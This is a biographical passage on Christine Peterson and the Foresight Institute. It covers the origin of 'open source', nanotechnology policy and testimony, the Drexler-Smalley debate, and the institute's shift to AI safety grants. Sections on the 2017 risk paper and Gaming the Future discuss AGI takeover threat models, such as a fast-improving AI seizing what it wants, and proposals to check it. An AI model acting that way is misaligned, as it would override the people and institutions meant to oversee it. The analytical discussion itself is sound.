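Others used the words "open source" about software before Peterson did. In 2006 she wrote that she knew of no confirmed use before 1998, but Lunduke (2021), in *Who really coined the term 'Open Source'?*, found several. The software company Caldera announced an "open source code model" for an operating system in September 1996. In a 1993 post to Usenet, an early internet discussion system, the programmer Jerome Schneider promised to release his tools with their source and wrote that "Open Source is best for everyone in the long run." A 1990 post mentions the "open source policy" of BSD, a family of operating systems.

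Lunduke's possible example from a 1987 National Security Agency document is much weaker because it describes software developed from "open source material", which probably has the older intelligence meaning of published information. Caldera's phrase may also just mean "source code that is open" rather than name a kind of software, but Schneider's post is harder to dismiss.

Peterson seems to have thought of the phrase independently. Others had used it before her, but nobody had campaigned to make it the name of a whole field. The Open Source Initiative's *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?* (2018) accepts the earlier uses and argues that the 1998 decision, followed by a formal definition and a list of approved licences, turned a description into an agreed term. The group adopted Peterson's suggestion, and Raymond, O'Reilly and Perens did most to spread the term. She gives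 Raymond and O'Reilly "the big credit".

### The paper on cyber, nanotechnology and AGI risks

Miller, who had liked the phrase in 1998, was still working with Peterson on security almost twenty years later. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* for a 2017 colloquium on catastrophic risk at the University of California, Los Angeles. In it, they look for ways to reduce the dangers of advanced technology without giving one authority control. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches and then exceeds people at every intellectual task.

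Peterson and colleagues pair each distant danger with a nearer one. A world safe from advanced nanotechnology would already be safe from biological weapons, because these use molecular machines of the kinds found in nature. A world safe from AGI would likewise have to be safe from ordinary cyberattacks. Work on the nearer danger therefore helps with the distant one.

Security comes first in their plan. They favour "capability-based" systems, in which a program can use only the specific resources that someone has given it, so a hijacked program does limited damage. Computer scientists have known the basic techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but nobody wants to rebuild a multi-trillion-dollar software industry. They propose growing secure systems alongside the old ones until the new ones can take over, as personal computers did from mainframes. A mathematical proof that software is secure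 does not depend on how clever the attacker is, so in principle it would hold against AGI too.

They thought cryptocurrency could provide a testing ground, because thieves quickly destroy weak systems there. In their own example, hackers exploited a known bug in 2016 to take about $60 million from The DAO, an investment program running on the Ethereum network. Ethereum's community then changed the underlying software to undo the theft. The authors called this a "terrible precedent". The example complicates their argument because it showed that people may rescue insecure software even where the rules are supposed to let it fail.

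They propose defending against nanotechnological weapons with a network of automatic monitors that watch each other and reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed beforehand. Engineers could design the defences openly, before anyone can build them, and all countries would then deploy them together. The authors concede that whoever could build them first might strike before the others were ready, and write, "We see no simple answer to this challenge." The network would also hold "an effective monopoly of force". That power could do harm even if the machinery were decentralised, because somebody would still have to agree on the rules it enforced.

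Their approach to AGI starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines. People usually agree to an exchange only if they expect to gain, so voluntary exchanges tend to help some without harming others. The authors would add many AI systems with different purposes to this civilisation, none able to dominate. They cite the US Constitution as a design meant to prevent the worst outcomes. They prefer this approach to giving a single machine the right goals, which would require settling philosophical questions that people have disputed for thousands of years.

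They also see that voluntary exchange is little use to people with nothing to offer. Once AGI makes human labour nearly worthless, most people will need capital. They propose an "Inheritance Day", when everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, most of it held in trust at first. They admit that nobody knows how to define an equal share. The ideas of Inheritance Day and the defensive network come from *Engines of Creation*. The security proposals build on Miller's research, but Peterson's own contribution is harder to identify.

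### *Gaming the Future*

The same three people developed these ideas into a book, *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022), which the Foresight Institute published. Before publication, a discussion group met monthly to hear talks based on draft chapters, according to *Intelligent Cooperation Intro* (Miller, Peterson and Duettmann). In October 2024 Duettmann began posting a simplified, updated version of the book online.

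*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) treats civilisation as a game that each generation inherits and passes on. It argues that people disagree about what a good future would be, and that some future players will be AI systems with values that may seem very strange to us. Since nobody can settle those differences in advance, it concludes that the safest rule is to let players cooperate when they choose to. Better contracts, including ones that software enforces, would let more of them do so.

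The book extends the paper's argument about monitoring with the example of smartphone cameras, which let citizens record the police as well as be recorded by them. This makes people with power more accountable without creating a new authority above them. The authors hope that cryptography can provide similar checks on dangerous technology while protecting privacy. But a camera records an abuse after it has started, and a biological weapon might do its damage before anyone could respond.

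The most serious objection is that voluntary cooperation works only while nobody is strong enough to ignore a refusal. If one AI system improved very quickly, it could take what it wanted instead of trading for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this "hard takeoff" central to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In their 2017 paper, Peterson and her co-authors agreed that it was more likely than a slow one. They replied that people who could control the first such system well enough to give it good goals could also prevent it from seizing power and spread the technology among many parties.

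That reply is aimed at someone who expects to control the machine. It doesn't help if nobody can, because many uncontrolled systems might be no safer than one, and rival developers may not wait while the leader shares its advantage. In the updated book, Duettmann writes that no law guarantees a future of growing cooperation, and that a winner-takes-all race could decide the outcome instead.

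## Advisory work and the institute's move toward AI and longevity

Peterson also presented her ideas about managing powerful technologies to lawmakers and other organisations. In the early 2000s, this work, like the institute's, was mostly about molecular nanotechnology.

### The safety guidelines and the 2003 testimony

From June 2000 to April 2006, the Foresight Institute worked with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing on guidelines for developing nanotechnology responsibly. Several of the guidelines cover machines that copy themselves. These machines must be unable to multiply in an uncontrolled natural environment, and their designers should limit how far they can spread and make them traceable. Where possible, developers should share the manufacturing technology only with responsible parties who have accepted the guidelines, but they can sell the products to anyone. The institute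 also suggested making copying depend on materials absent from nature and on encrypted codes that expire.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil described these rules to Congress on 9 April 2003, at the hearing where Peterson testified. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he judged that they would probably prevent accidents but could not stop a determined attacker, who might, for example, give a machine enough memory to keep its copying codes and pass them on. Peterson also regarded deliberate abuse as the most serious danger, listing the rapid production of ordinary weapons, surveillance with tiny sensors, and "smart" chemical weapons.

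Peterson proposed an open international research programme, with a parallel project to verify arms control. She wanted governments to discourage patents on basic parts such as molecular gears, so that no company could shut out its competitors, and to consider "open source"-style terms for publicly funded research.

Peterson opposed delaying the development of molecular manufacturing. She argued that a project in 2003 would have to be large, so other countries could see and monitor it, but that as laboratory tools improved, smaller groups could do the same work in places that were hard to watch. The safest course might therefore be a fast, well-funded, open project, which by the estimates she cited could succeed in 10 to 15 years. Nobody started one, so those estimates remain untested. Her case for openness was also in tension with her warning that it would be "militarily disastrous" if no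 democracy developed the technology first, because a rival government that believed her would have had good reason to run its own secret programme.

Her only request for the bill before the committee was the feasibility review by unbiased physicists. Without agreement on whether molecular manufacturing was possible, she said, nobody would fund its development or study its social effects properly. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, singled out the request in its report on the hearing.

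Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, called nanorobots science fiction and said they distracted people from the unknown health effects of nanoscale particles, some of which were already in sunscreen. She asked Congress to spend five per cent of nanotechnology research money on social, ethical and environmental studies. Peterson agreed that somebody should study the particles but expected their effects on society to be modest compared with those of molecular manufacturing.

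The political scientist Langdon Winner proposed panels of ordinary citizens to examine the technology. According to NetFuture, a newsletter he wrote for, the bill the House passed that May included the idea. Peterson got only part of what she wanted. The final law, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together without a machine to position them. The National Research Council's reviewers considered molecular manufacturing anyway. They concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient it might become, and they recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

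### The Drexler-Smalley debate and federal money

*Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Smalley, who taught at Rice, had stated his two main objections in 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to control many atoms around the site of each reaction, and that "fingers" made of atoms would be too fat to fit there. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

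Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, because an assembler would only position a reactive molecule and let it react. Cells already build proteins without gripping each atom separately.

Smalley then asked what chemistry the machine would use. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. If the machine worked without water, Drexler had to explain what would take its place. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would replace the random motion of molecules in a liquid, and that keeping reactive molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley did not accept this, because pushing two molecules together does not ensure that they react as intended. He also accused Drexler and his circle of scaring children with stories of runaway nanorobots.

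Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer. A general-purpose assembler needs a large set of reliable reactions, and in 2003 Drexler had calculations but no working set.

After Smalley's death in 2005, Peterson gave her view of the dispute in Robert Wiblin's *Christine Peterson on the '80s futurist movement* (2017), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. As she understood it, Smalley had liked *Engines of Creation* so much that he gave copies to Rice's trustees, and he turned against Drexler only when the press began to dwell on the dangers. She did not think he was arguing that molecular nanotechnology was impossible. His complaint about frightened children supports part of her account, but in print he argued at length that assemblers could not work.

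Peterson also recalled that an experiment had ended an earlier argument over whether anyone could place single atoms. In 1989, IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name. Smalley was asking how to bond atoms into almost any product, which is much harder.

Federal money meanwhile went to nanotechnology in the broad sense. *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) describes a bill that would authorise up to $350 million for nanoscale research at the National Science Foundation alone. The final law authorised about $3.7 billion across several agencies over four years. The broad definition let chemists, physicists and materials scientists apply for this money to continue work they already knew how to do. Drexler argued in 2004 that fear of its dangers had helped push his version of nanotechnology out of the federal programme.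 Scientific doubt is at least as good an explanation, since Peterson herself had told Congress that the lack of agreement on feasibility was blocking the money.

### State advice, a new name and the 2007 roadmap

Peterson then served on California's Blue Ribbon Task Force on Nanotechnology, which in December 2005 published its advice on building up the state's nanotechnology industry. Mike Honda, a congressman on the House committee that had heard her testimony, was one of the task force's two conveners. According to the National Space Society, she was also on the editorial advisory board of *Nanotech Briefs*, a NASA-branded magazine about new research. Her biographies list both posts but don't describe her work in them.

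While it was called the Foresight Nanotech Institute, the organisation focused more on nanotechnology in the broad sense. From 2005 to 2008 it published a weekly digest on how near-term nanotechnology might help with needs such as clean energy, clean water, farming, health and longevity.

Foresight also tried to answer the common complaint that nobody had shown how to get from existing laboratory work to molecular manufacturing. It produced *Productive Nanosystems: A Technology Roadmap* with the research organisation Battelle, using money from the Waitt Family Foundation and Sun Microsystems. Several dozen people worked on it, and they held some of their meetings at US national laboratories. Foresight and Battelle released the 198-page roadmap at a conference on 9–10 October 2007.

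The route begins with DNA and proteins, which chemists can already design to fold into chosen shapes. These would hold other components in place to form simple molecular machines, which would build parts from tougher materials. Later machines would position parts mechanically instead of relying on self-assembly, and the last stage would be a desktop factory. The route follows the general plan of Drexler's 1981 paper. The institute's history does not mention Peterson in its account of the roadmap.

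### Artificial intelligence, from 2010

In January 2010, while Hall was president, the institute held a conference on how molecular manufacturing and AGI might advance each other. Hall wrote at the time that nanotechnology was "shaping up differently from the neat visions" of 1989.

The institute next approached AI mainly as a tool. It held workshops on AI for scientific progress in September 2016 and on AI for atomic precision in May 2017. Both were small, lasted two and a half days and used the DesignShop process. In 2017 the institute also began its fellowships, which now last one year and are for early-career scientists, engineers and innovators.

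That year Peterson also described a workshop that treated AGI as a danger. The institute had noticed that AI safety groups did not talk to one another enough. Many of their members were coming to San Francisco for a conference, so it invited them a day early. They discussed the possibility that AGI would arrive within ten years. Most still expected it later, but Peterson wanted plans that would work on either schedule. The institute then held workshops in 2018 and 2019 on cooperation over AGI between countries and companies. Once other organisations had taken up that subject, it turned to bringing computer security and AI safety researchers together.

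Peterson explained the change to Wiblin by saying, "First you have to fix the AGI problem." Twenty or thirty years earlier, people in her circle had debated whether nanotechnology or AI would come first, and by 2017 most of them expected AI to. If they were right, nanotechnology would arrive in a world that AGI had already changed, which made it hard even to plan for.

She also expected AI to find flaws in software automatically within a few years, which would put food, water and electricity supplies at risk. She passed on a drastic proposal from someone she did not name: the US National Security Agency would announce that in ten years it would publish every software flaw it knew of, so that everyone had to move to secure systems by then. When Wiblin asked why companies would not simply repair the flaws, Peterson compared existing software to a rusty pail in which new holes keep appearing.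 The plan would put pressure on software companies, but hospitals or power stations that missed the deadline would be exposed to anyone who read the list.

### Longevity

Peterson's interest in longer life dates from her student years, and she has also pursued it outside the institute. She chaired the Personalized Life Extension Conferences, which the National Space Society describes as part of her for-profit work.

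She argued to Wiblin that ageing takes more years of human life than any disease and also burdens poorer countries, which have to care for frail old people before becoming rich. She favoured Aubrey de Grey's strategy of repairing the damage of ageing instead of trying to stop every process that causes it. Wiblin objected that preventing a global catastrophe might do more for future generations. Peterson replied that people should look for the problem where they have the most leverage, and that not everyone needed to work on ageing.

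In 2017 she thought such research could help people in their twenties, and possibly her own generation. She was more cautious on the institute's *Existential Hope* podcast, where, according to the institute, she said she would be surprised if there were no major improvements in health and longevity within 100 years. Cryonics is her fallback. She called the technical odds of revival "excellent", far above Wiblin's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, and thought social disruption was a greater risk than technical failure because it could interrupt the long storage.

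Duettmann ran the institute's own longevity work. She directed its Biotech & Health Extension programme and helped start a Longevity Prize, according to the Foresight Institute.

### The AI grants and the Nodes

AI was the largest programme in the institute's budget by 2024. In its audited accounts for that year, the Foresight Institute (2026) reported spending $1.52 million on its AI Safety Program, about 41 per cent of total expenses of $3.75 million. AI's true share was probably higher, because the accounts do not divide salaries and event costs by subject.

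Donors strongly influenced this shift. They gave $4.49 million in cryptocurrency, nearly half of the institute's income for the year, restricted to AI safety and an endowment. At the end of 2024 the institute held $1.42 million for AI safety and $2.03 million in a "WBE Endowment". The institute uses "WBE" for whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a working brain in software, which it had begun to examine as a possible route to safer AI. The fund for the Feynman Prizes held $422,000, and no restricted fund was specifically for longevity.

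In November 2025 the institute announced two AI Nodes, shared workplaces that offer their members grants and computing power. In *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*, the institute also told applicants that all grants would now favour "AI-first" projects, which rely mainly on AI to make progress. The Berlin Node held open houses on 1 and 19 March 2026, before its formal launch, according to the institute.

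The terms of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* grants have changed quickly. In June 2026, the program offered about $3 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to $100,000, across seven areas, including longevity and molecular nanotechnology. Grants in those two areas were smaller than in the safety areas, and applicants did not have to show that their projects would reduce the risks of AI.

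By the autumn, the Foresight Institute had replaced the seven areas with three: computers that communities own, coordination and accountability, and AI-first work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Typical grants now started at $30,000. Both Nodes were open, and a partner organisation was running a third in Cape Town. Applications closed on 31 October, and reviews take about three months, so this round was still undecided when Peterson became interim president.

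The case for the Nodes resembles the argument of *Gaming the Future*. The institute fears that a few companies will control the computers, talent and decisions, and it wants many independent centres instead. But $3 million a year buys very little computing power by those companies' standards. The grants may produce useful tools and research without much changing who controls the most powerful systems.

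The institute's list of past funding recipients includes Mark Miller, Peterson's co-author, and Naomi Brockwell of the Ludlow Institute, which Peterson advises. Staff review the proposals and send the strong ones to technical advisers. Nothing on record shows that Peterson was involved in either award.

### A return to 1986 or a new mission?

The institute presents its current range of subjects as the one it started with. *Engines of Creation* supports that, and Peterson told Wiblin that the founding documents allow work on any technology. The first post on the institute's blog, Nanodot, in May 2000, was about a paper on designing a general AI that could rewrite its own code.

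But the institute's priorities have changed. In *Engines*, AI was mainly an aid to molecular manufacturing, and as late as 2017 Peterson called nanotechnology the institute's "primary focus". Now the institute treats AI as both the main danger and the main tool, and expects nanotechnologists to use it. The institute began by educating the public and bringing researchers together, and it now also spends a large part of its money on other people's research.

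Several people led the change. Hall held the AGI conference five years before Duettmann joined the staff, and the 2016 workshop also came before her presidency. In 2017, Peterson argued publicly for more work on AI. According to the Foresight Institute, Duettmann then led the grants, fellowships and other programmes, so she led most of the expansion of the AI work.

### Recent advisory roles and talks

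Peterson's outside roles have followed a similar path. She is on the National Space Society's board of strategic advisers and has advised two health organisations, the Global Healthspan Policy Institute and the biotechnology start-up Ligandal. A biography for the March 2025 conference Funding the Commons also lists the Ludlow Institute and the Animal Pain Research Institute, and describes her as a board observer at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, a post that normally means attending board meetings without a vote. The biography describes her work as that of "a connector". None of these organisations is known to have published an account of what she did for it.

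Peterson has also kept speaking at Vision Weekends. Her talks at Vision Weekend US 2024 and in Puerto Rico in 2025 share the main title *Keeping the Future on Track*. At the London meeting of 5–7 June 2026, she spoke about the institute's first forty years and its next forty. The institute has released recordings of all three talks but no written summary of her arguments.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann were among the speakers on a panel at Funding the Commons about how a world with many competing AI systems might turn out well. They were to discuss open source software, training AI across many separate computers, and the balance between attack and defence.

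This interest sets her apart from the best-known AI organisation she advises, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. In *Gaming the Future*, Peterson and her co-authors put their hopes in many systems that keep one another in check. MIRI's website identifies her only as the founder of Foresight, so her advisory role is no evidence that she shares its view.
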